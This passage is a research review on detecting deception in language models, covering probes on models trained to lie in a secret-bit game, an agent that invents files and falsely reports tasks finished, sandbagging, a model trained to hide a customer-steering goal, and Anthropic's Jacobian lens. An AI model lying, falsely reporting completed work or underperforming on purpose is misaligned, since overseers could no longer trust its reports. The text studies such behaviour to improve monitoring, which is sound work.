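AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

The two AUROCs sum to 1 because either s₁ is higher, s₀ is higher or they tie. For example, suppose the trials with a bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and those with a bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs (0.6 and 0.5) is in the right order for the truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 with the labels reversed.

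Jayabahu's remedy, mixed fitting, trains the probe on ally and rival trials together, with the truth as the label. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would now be wrong on every rival trial. In the invented example, the best solution uses t alone.

### Results for Gemma and other models

After training, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. Jayabahu probed the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, and tested the probes on about 150 new rival trials per training run. At the last of 42 layers, the ally-trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth across three runs, while the mixed probe scored 1.000 in all three on the same activations. A probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer add up to one on these trials, so the ally-trained probe scored 0.994 for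 the prescribed answer.

The ally-trained probe starts to fail a little past the middle of the network. In one run its score fell to 0.354 by layer 26, 0.008 by layer 27, and 0.000 from layer 29 to the end. In the other two runs the probe still worked at layer 16 but fell to about 0.86 by layer 24. The mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. These results fit the explanation suggested for the Alice and Bob models, that late layers represent the model's upcoming answer as well as the truth.

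Other models gave similar results, with two exceptions.

| Model | How it learned to deceive | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, with changed training settings | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards that no longer favoured constant lying | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions in the prompt | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
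| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions in the prompt | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, with the original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards, with the original settings | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models, Llama and Mistral, gave every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit: Llama always said 1 and Mistral always said 0. Each was therefore wrong about half the time, which can look like partly learned deception. A model that never computes the opposite of the secret bit may not need to represent it. That could explain why the ally-trained probe did not reverse, though Jayabahu did not test this.

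At the last layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the directions of the mixed probe and the ally-trained probe was between 0.53 and 0.59. The mixed probe is therefore not simply the ally-trained probe with its sign changed, which would give a similarity of −1.

The probe's score can also reverse on a model that was only instructed to deceive, so a reversed score doesn't show that training taught a model to hide the truth. Jayabahu compared reward-trained and instructed versions of eight models from families other than Llama. Both versions played the game perfectly, and the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on both models in every pair. An earlier comparison on Llama-3.1-8B had seemed to show an effect of training, because the probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one. But that instructed model was worse at the game and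 lied on only 73.5% of rival trials.

The score also doesn't track how often a model lies. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer probe kept a perfect AUROC until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time. In one run, the AUROC then fell to zero while the rate of lying rose by about six percentage points. A probe on a middle layer was 86% to 100% accurate at every point Jayabahu checked.

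### Refitting the probe for each condition

Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts or stages of training. They can train a new probe for each condition, called refitting, or apply one trained probe unchanged to all of them. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals and a version of the game without the letter code. The model's weights were the same throughout.

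Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials at the last layer. A frozen probe trained on one wording's ally trials scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 wordings.

The largest gap came from the most forceful wording. The refitted probe scored 1.000 when the instruction was always to lie and never to reveal the value, but 0.080 when the instruction also demanded this on every request, without exception. The frozen probe scored 0.986 on the trials with the added demand. The activations did change with the wording, but the frozen probe's direction still separated true bits of 1 from true bits of 0, so the low refitted score doesn't show that the added demand made the model suppress the truth. Both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials with that wording, so a test on honest answers would not have exposed the refitted probe's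 failure.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that other deception probes are just as sensitive to their training prompts. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to distinguish a prompt asking for honesty from one asking for dishonesty, varying the prompts, the facts that followed them, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on a fixed set of test responses, while the choice among three layers accounted for 2.7%.

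A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the original game, unchanged, to a harder version, and its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Mixed probes trained on the harder version reached 1.000 by layer 24. The truth can therefore still be linearly readable in a new setting even when a low frozen score shows that one direction has not kept its meaning there.

### Whether the mixed probe reads more than the prompt

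The prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe's perfect score may come from a copy of the input that the residual stream carries to the last layer. Jayabahu considers this the most important limitation of the result.

The harder version of the game helps test whether the probe was reading a copied token. The prompt gives two quantities and a rule, such as that the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. Some prompts say "more" instead of "fewer", so the bit is the exclusive-or of which quantity is larger and which rule applies. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, linear probes could read each of these two facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16, while the mixed probe for the bit was still near chance at those layers and reached 1.000 by layer 24. This delay is good evidence that the probe was not reading a copied token. A frozen mixed probe also worked on prompts with different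 subjects and wording, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

However, no model deceived reliably in this version. The instructed Gemma lied on 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and three attempts to teach the game with rewards failed. The ally-trained probe's score fell no lower than 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in a Qwen2.5-14B model with similar instructions, so the near-zero result has been found only for bits that the prompt states.

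The harder version also shows that mixed fitting removes only the aliasing it targets. If every training prompt uses the "more" rule, the bit always matches which quantity is larger, for both allies and rivals. When Jayabahu trained a mixed probe on such prompts and tested it on the opposite rule, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20.

The comparison between the two probes is also uneven because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples, roughly twice as many as the ally-trained one. Half of the mixed probe's examples were rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the result shows that the truth is linearly readable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also needs labelled deceptive trials, which limits its use for monitoring. The same requirement limited the probe retrained on Bob's prompts.

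Jayabahu also tested whether the models use the directions that the probes found, but the interventions did not settle it. In the instructed Gemma, adding different amounts of the ally-trained direction at layer 32 moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% when the secret bit was 1. The mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%, so the better truth probe had less influence on the answer. Because the push was the same on every trial, even the larger effect could mean either that it changed what the model treats as true or that it just made the answer "1" more likely. Ablation was also inconclusive, because a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly after Jayabahu removed the mixed direction from the reward-trained Gemma.

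### Checking a published probe failure

In a more realistic setting, Natarajan and colleagues report that their baseline probe scored below chance, with an AUROC of 0.374, on a set of responses from MASK, a benchmark in which a prompt pressures a model to lie about facts it can state correctly. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused this failure, but the experiments with the secret bit suggest several ways to examine it.

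One is to ask what else the probe could have learned from its training labels. Many deception probes learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to be dishonest, which is not the same as detecting lies. If a model lies on a fraction h of trials under the honest instruction and d under the dishonest one, and the two are equally common, the labels "told to deceive" and "is lying" agree on a fraction

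½[(1 − h) + d]

of the trials. With h = 0 and d = 0.89, this is 0.945. The remaining 5.5% are the only trials that can separate the two labels, and collecting 25 of them would take about 455 trials. If the model always obeys, there are none.

Natarajan and colleagues avoided this overlap by putting the same factual statements after both instructions, so their probe learned to distinguish the instructions rather than true and false statements. They suspect that the baseline probe treats true answers as deceptive when a role calls for a lie. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. If this happens often in the MASK responses, it would push the score below 0.5.

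The most direct test of such a suspicion uses cases where the possible labels disagree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. After each answer, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was right. Correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, so Lu selected correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. In each of four models, Lu used correct and incorrect answers in mathematics to find a direction and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank the wrong but endorsed answers above the correct but rejected ones, with AUROCs for correctness between 0.126 and 0.433. The directions evidently followed the model's judgement more than correctness. Lu included only confident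 judgements on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in normal use.

Training a new probe on the data where the old one failed shows whether the information is still there. Natarajan and colleagues did this for ten datasets and got AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine. They don't name the tenth, so the MASK set is probably, but not certainly, among the nine. Changing the training prompts while keeping the test responses fixed also helps. A probe trained on prompts about giving convenient but inaccurate answers scored 0.697 on the same MASK responses. The model and its activations had not changed, so the 0.374 is not by itself evidence that the model had dropped the distinction.

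A model that gives every rival the same answer, as Llama and Mistral did, can still have an overall lying rate near 50%, so researchers should report the rate separately for each correct answer. They should also check that the model is reliable when it is supposed to be honest.

A failed probe's original training data may be enough to find a better direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-playing scenarios. It scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They took the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most and used labelled examples from each new task to choose about 15 of them. A probe restricted to these directions scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, although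 its weights still came only from the role-playing data.

Choosing directions this way still requires labelled examples of deception from the new task. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe what each direction seemed to represent and to judge whether it would generalise. Using the 19 directions the model rated highest raised the insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

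## Signs of deception before the answer, and which layers carry them

In the secret-bit game, the probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model's one-letter answer. A monitor has more time to detect deception in an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as file search. If the agent's activations already differ between runs that will end in an honest report and runs that will end in a false one, someone could step in before the agent misleads anyone.

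### Predicting an agent's false report

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B. They gave the agent tasks it could not complete as asked, for example because a download tool was missing or a file did not exist. None of the tasks included an instruction to deceive. In some runs the agent reported the problem, and in others it guessed or invented a file and presented the task as finished. The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500 more, with each set split evenly between honest and deceptive runs.

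For each run, they found the decisive step, the first step where the agent's behaviour reveals how the run will end, and gave the detector only the steps before it. The detector averages the activations at each layer, first over the tokens the agent wrote in a step and then over the steps, and stacks the averages from all layers. It then checks whether the result is closer to the honest training runs or the deceptive ones, using a similarity measure learned from those runs.

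A detector given every step before the decisive one had an AUROC of 0.894, and one given all but the last seven of those steps had an AUROC of 0.904. The two figures may describe different sets of runs, because only runs with at least eight steps before the decision have any left after seven are removed, so the higher figure doesn't show that the signal is stronger earlier. When Li and colleagues counted from the start of each run, the average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, barely better than guessing, and 0.80 after ten.

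This rise could occur simply because the agent meets the obstacle as the run goes on and reacts to it, perhaps by searching again or trying a substitute, and its activations reflect those events. A monitor might notice much of this in the agent's text. Giving a classifier only the text of the same steps would show how much the activations add.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects what the agent does. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest runs to get a direction pointing towards honesty. Whenever the detector flagged a test run, they added double this direction to the activations at every layer while the agent continued.

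| How the run ended without steering | Flagged runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptively | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honestly | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Across all 500 runs, steering raised the share that ended honestly from 50% to 71.6%, so the directions do influence the outcome, though steering also turned 13 honest runs deceptive. Because the detector and the steering both used all layers at once, the study can't show which layers carry the signal. Li and colleagues also caution that their labels record observable behaviour, not intent, so the detector predicts how a run will end but doesn't establish why.

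### Where in the network deception is readable

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, examined each layer separately in six models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. (Their abstract mentions Llama models, but the methods list only models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two that DeepSeek trained further to reason.) They asked each model to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and trained linear probes on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

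Probe accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and declined slightly after that. At the peak, it was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models, and about 90% in the 7B reasoning model. The smallest models were also worse at producing deceptive arguments on request, so some of this difference may come from the arguments themselves. The probes were applied to finished arguments, so the results show which layers make a false argument recognisable, and these may not be the layers where a model decides to make one.

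Boxo and colleagues then removed one probe direction after another, as in amnesic probing, until a new probe did no better than chance. This took about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and the 7B reasoning model.

But 100 directions are not 100 kinds of deception. A probe trained on limited data finds a direction slightly different from the best one, and removing it leaves some of the signal behind. Suppose that true and false arguments differ by (1, 0) and the probe's direction is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the part of the difference that lies along the probe leaves

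(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

This still has a length of 0.6, so the next probe can find it. A single distinction could use up several removals this way.

In three other models, researchers settled on deception probes at very different depths:

| Model | Layer | Total layers | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 80 | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 42 | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47 | 64 | 73% |

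Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used the Llama layer to reproduce a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and chose the Qwen layer after trying every layer with ten pairs of training instructions. Natarajan and colleagues compared three layers of Gemma and kept layer 20 because the choice made little difference.

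These fractions are poor evidence of where each model represents deception. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.963 on role-playing scenarios, while the Qwen probe scored 0.791 on role-playing and only 0.606 at telling true answers from common misconceptions. When a probe is as weak as Qwen's, chance variation in the data can decide which layer scores best. In Gemma, the three layers all lie between 48% and 74% of depth, so finding little difference among them doesn't rule out a large difference nearer the input.

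The Qwen probe was also less useful than asking the model to judge its own answers. Casademunt and colleagues tried both on politically sensitive questions, such as ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which Qwen3 32B often answers falsely but sometimes truthfully. The probe flagged 86% of untruthful answers but also 43% of truthful ones. When the researchers asked Qwen to judge its answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of untruthful answers and 8% of truthful ones.

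The best depth for a probe may differ between lies told by the same model. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, probed Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth. They trained linear probes on data that included outright fabrications and tested them on four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained a new probe on each kind, using the activations at a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

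| Kind of lie | AUROC at 20% of depth | AUROC at 66% of depth | New probe for this kind of lie (20%, 66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making false claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about hazardous science | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

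The deeper layer was better for the first two kinds of lie and much worse for the third, but the new probes did fairly well at both depths on every kind. Depth may therefore affect whether a direction learned from other lies still works more than it affects whether a lie is readable.

### Why one probe does not fit every kind of deception

On the last kind of lie in the table, the original probe ranked most of the lies below the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a fabrication. The experiments with the secret bit suggest that the probe may instead have learned something that goes with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other. A fabrication adds a claim, while a false denial withholds the claim that the honest answer makes ("I know how to do this"). A probe that responds to bold claims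 would therefore rank the denials below the honest answers, even if the model represented lying the same way in both datasets. Of the types of training lie that Moustafa and colleagues compared, omissions gave the highest score on these denials at both depths, which fits this explanation.

Natarajan and colleagues tried to match probes to kinds of deception. They wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types, including white lies, concealment, evasion and bluffing, and trained a probe on each pair. Across ten test sets, the usual probe, trained on a general instruction to be honest or deceptive, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe they could select in advance reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 separately for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

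That last figure is optimistic because they used the test labels to choose each probe. As a check, they picked the best probe on one half of each test set. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test scenarios for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three probes in only 8. Knowing what kind of deception to expect helps, but not reliably.

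Six of the probes for the 16 types of deception, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had scores with an average correlation of 0.85, so they largely detect the same thing. Monitoring a model might therefore require only a handful of probes rather than one for each type.

### One layer or many

Averaging over layers avoids having to choose one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, used this approach to predict false answers. At each layer, their method picks the attention head whose output best separates the training examples, and fits a linear probe to that output at the last token of the prompt. If L₁, …, Lₘ are the probes' scores at the m layers, the final score is simply

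L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m.

Averaging helps because the errors specific to each layer's score partly cancel. Suppose that true and false statements differ by 1 in their average score at every layer, and that each score has two independent errors with variance 1, one shared by all layers and one specific to that layer. A single layer's score then has variance 2, so the gap between true and false statements is 1/√2, or about 0.71, standard deviations. Averaging 32 layers reduces the variance to 1 + 1/32, which widens the gap to 0.98 standard deviations. Adding more layers can't improve this much further, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

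One might expect to do better by giving the more accurate layers more weight. The classical method for this, Fisher's linear discriminant, picks the weights w that maximise

(wᵀd)² / (wᵀΣw),

where d lists the gap between false and true statements at each layer, and Σ describes how the scores vary together. Guo and colleagues compared the options for statements that a prompt presents as true or false, using six models and three datasets.

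| Method | Average AUROC over 18 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Best single layer on the training data | 0.875 |
| Learned weights for all layers | 0.896 |
| Equal weights for all layers | 0.897 |

Equal weighting beat the single layer in all 18 comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.052. It never differed from learned weighting by more than 0.0072.

Reweighting adds little because differences between the layers mostly repeat what the average already contains. Suppose the later of two layers always gives twice the score of the earlier one, so that a false statement scores 1 and 2 and a true one scores −1 and −2. The difference between the layers is 1 for the false statement and −1 for the true one, which separates them perfectly. But the difference is always two-thirds of the average, so it adds no new information. Guo and colleagues found a similar but less complete overlap in real models.

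Learned weights can also do worse than equal weights when training data is scarce. For a network with 64 layers, the method has to estimate 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 variances and covariances. When Guo and colleagues cut the training data to a sixteenth, the learned weights did worse than equal ones in every comparison, by as much as 0.092. A standard correction that pulls the estimates towards simpler values prevented most of this loss, but the result was again close to that of equal weights.

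HalluTracer had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with other detectors. Eighteen of these were the tests on statements in the prompt. Only the other six involved predicting whether the model's own answer would contain a factual error, using a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. HalluTracer came first in five of those six, and its scores across all six ranged from 0.71 to 0.81. A false answer is not necessarily a lie, since a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it sincerely.

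Averaging is also risky for detecting deception because some late probes may follow the model's output instead of the truth, as they did in the Alice and Bob models. This is why Mallen and colleagues proposed taking the earliest informative layer. If two middle layers score a false answer at +1 each and two late layers score it at −2 each, the average is −0.5 and the monitor misses the answer. Averaging with equal weights reduces random errors, but correcting probes that learned to track something other than the truth takes different training data, as in mixed fitting.

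In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on much more varied data, about 153,000 conversations from 28 sources. Each one is labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. All the probes use six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest detector averages linear probes, one per layer, and leaves out layers that fit the training data poorly. The most flexible is a small transformer that combines layers and tokens.

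On the politically sensitive questions from Casademunt and colleagues, every detector had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model, although this test included only clearly true or clearly false answers. In another test, the researchers first established which answer a model gave consistently to a multiple-choice question, then added a supposed answer key to the prompt to make it switch. The small transformer consistently beat the average of linear probes on this test. This doesn't contradict the result for HalluTracer, because the gain may come from the transformer's ability to read more tokens and combine them nonlinearly rather than from weighting the layers differently.

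### What would count as evidence of intent

Hollinsworth and colleagues aim only to detect "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes are false, and explicitly leave intent aside. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes. The conversation may contain clear proof, such as a tool's output. The model may give a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure to answer falsely. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact.

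The third kind allowed a test in which the text can't be used to distinguish a lie from an honest answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. A model without the goal gives the same denial honestly. Their probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995, using only the activations, with the written reasoning removed.

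The probe flagged only 2% of the denials the model gave to customers on the free plan, for whom training had kept it close to its original behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model does not believe it has the goal. If so, the model wasn't lying and the probe correctly left most of the denials unflagged, but testing only the free plan would have missed a goal that the model pursues elsewhere.

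A simpler measure did about as well on the eight models trained to hide something. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the small transformer. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on models of this kind. Cooney and colleagues point out that all such tests are circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method can already expose.

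Natarajan and colleagues go further and argue that their probes detect the intent to deceive. They use the same facts for both instructions and leave out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe can't learn whether the fact is true. This rules out the content of the statement as an explanation, but not the effect of the instruction, and the general probe also flagged harmless fiction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which developers often present a probe as a deception detector when its training signal is effectively that of a lie detector.

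Intent adds a purpose to the belief, because the model says something it takes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an agent with that purpose and an agent that fills any gap with plausible content out of habit could invent the same file and receive the same label. They should behave differently if the user already knows that the file is missing:

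| What the user knows | Agent that aims to mislead | Agent that fills gaps out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the missing file | Invents the file | Invents the file |
| That the file is missing | Has no reason to invent it | Invents the file |

Such a difference would be evidence of intent if it held across many tasks and if the agent, when asked neutrally, said each time that the file did not exist. It would not be conclusive, since training could also teach an agent to be honest whenever the user seems well informed. Researchers could strengthen the case by finding activations that represent what the user knows and changing them without changing the prompt. If the agent then stopped inventing files but still said, when asked neutrally, that the file did not exist, its false reports would depend on what it expected the user to believe. Steering towards the average honest run can't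 establish this, because it may also make an agent more cautious or less eager to finish.

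## Abstract concepts in Claude's middle layers and their replacement near the output

A deception probe detects one property, which researchers must choose and label in advance. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that needs no labels and turns a layer's activations into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to study Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They found that the middle layers hold abstract concepts absent from both the prompt and the reply, and that in the last few layers the list switches to the next token. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network.

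### The Jacobian lens

A language model uses a fixed matrix, W_U, to convert its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the output but tends to give gibberish in much earlier layers, where the same concepts lie along different directions.

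The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do. At a given layer and token position, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change in each number of the activation would change each number in the final layer, at that position and at every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix. They average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix, J, for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J, rescale the result as the model normally does, apply W_U and sort the scores. In symbols, for layer ℓ,

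J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages and all positions t and t′ ≥ t,

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

The averaging matters because a direction can have opposite effects in different contexts. Suppose raising one number in a layer raises the score for "spider" at a rate of 2 in one passage and 4 in another. Raising a second number changes the score at a rate of +5 in the first passage and −5 in the second. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens uses the first number and leaves out the second, even though the second has the larger effect in both passages. The lens therefore finds directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word, now or later.

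The method also gives each token its own direction in each layer, which researchers can use to edit the model's activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle-layer readout contains "spider". Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

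### Three regions

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three regions, based largely on four measurements of the lens:

| Measurement | Early "sensory" layers (0 to about 38) | Middle "workspace" layers (about 38 to 92) | Late "motor" layers (after about 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Peakedness of the word scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
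| Persistence of the top word across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the layer's dimensions that the word directions span | Small | Large | Larger still |

Peakedness here is excess kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are far from the rest. The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised brain processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

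In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the middle-layer readouts included "fruit", "imagine" and "orange", but in the final layers the top readout was "edly", the rest of "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then again to the next piece of the sentence.

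### Whether the lens creates the boundaries

All four measurements depend on the lens, which is least reliable in the early layers because they are furthest from the output. An uninformative readout there might mean only that an average linear map can't describe all the processing that follows.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not use the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

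(1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

At each layer they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for pure B and pure A. In the early layers, its position changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly at some value of α. This is good evidence that something in the model changes by that depth. However, the switch had been growing sharper since about layer 21, so the boundary is less abrupt than the regions' names suggest.

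The test does not support the late boundary, because the switch stays about equally sharp all the way to the output. The method also partly creates this boundary. Close to the final layer, the lens has almost no processing left to approximate, so its readout must approach the model's next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition of what separates the middle region from the late one.

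The choice of lens also affects what a layer appears to contain. On a question with Mars as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output, gave "red" from layer 38 on. The Jacobian lens's directions seem closer to what the model uses, since ablating them on questions with an intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions.

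An independent reproduction suggests that the Jacobian lens also works on models other than Claude. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applied it to Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the readout shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the Jacobian lens can read intermediate concepts at earlier layers than the logit lens can, but a single prompt without an intervention provides little evidence about the three regions.

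### About 25 directions and a tenth of the variance

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the middle layers hold in this form by approximating each activation as a sum of a few word directions with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. They kept adding directions until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 directions, which together accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that this does not mean these words take up a tenth of the model's dimensions or contain a tenth of its information.

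The 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of them at any moment across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout after the model had read the first few, including ones it had not yet read, so the readout evidently reflected the category. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

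For *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic invited outside responses to the study. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 is far above most estimates of human working memory, which are around three or four items, but that many of the words may be facets of one object or scene. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are concerned that a count of active directions could instead be too low, because the lens misses concepts that have no word direction.

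A small share of the variance can still have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations that represent a concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, then swapped that item's representation for another's in only one part at a time, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

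They also found that these directions connect unusually strongly to later parts of the network, with feed-forward layers amplifying them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Butlin and colleagues caution that this may follow from how the lens works. The lens selects directions for their influence on future words, so they would be expected to have large effects inside the network, even if each direction produces those effects through a different mechanism.

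The model can also use information outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to continue the passage or to name a famous author who wrote in its language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It therefore used the readable word only when naming the author.

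In another task, the model continued text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. It broke lines at about the right place even though no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the count. So a concept can be missing from the readout while the model is using it.

### Concepts with no single-word name

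Each direction belongs to one token, so the lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so the readout contains only "black". "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words that a person has to connect.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for all words and adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. This lens reads "blackmail" as a whole. They also used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

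The original lens did much worse as names grew from one token to four, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes gives the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

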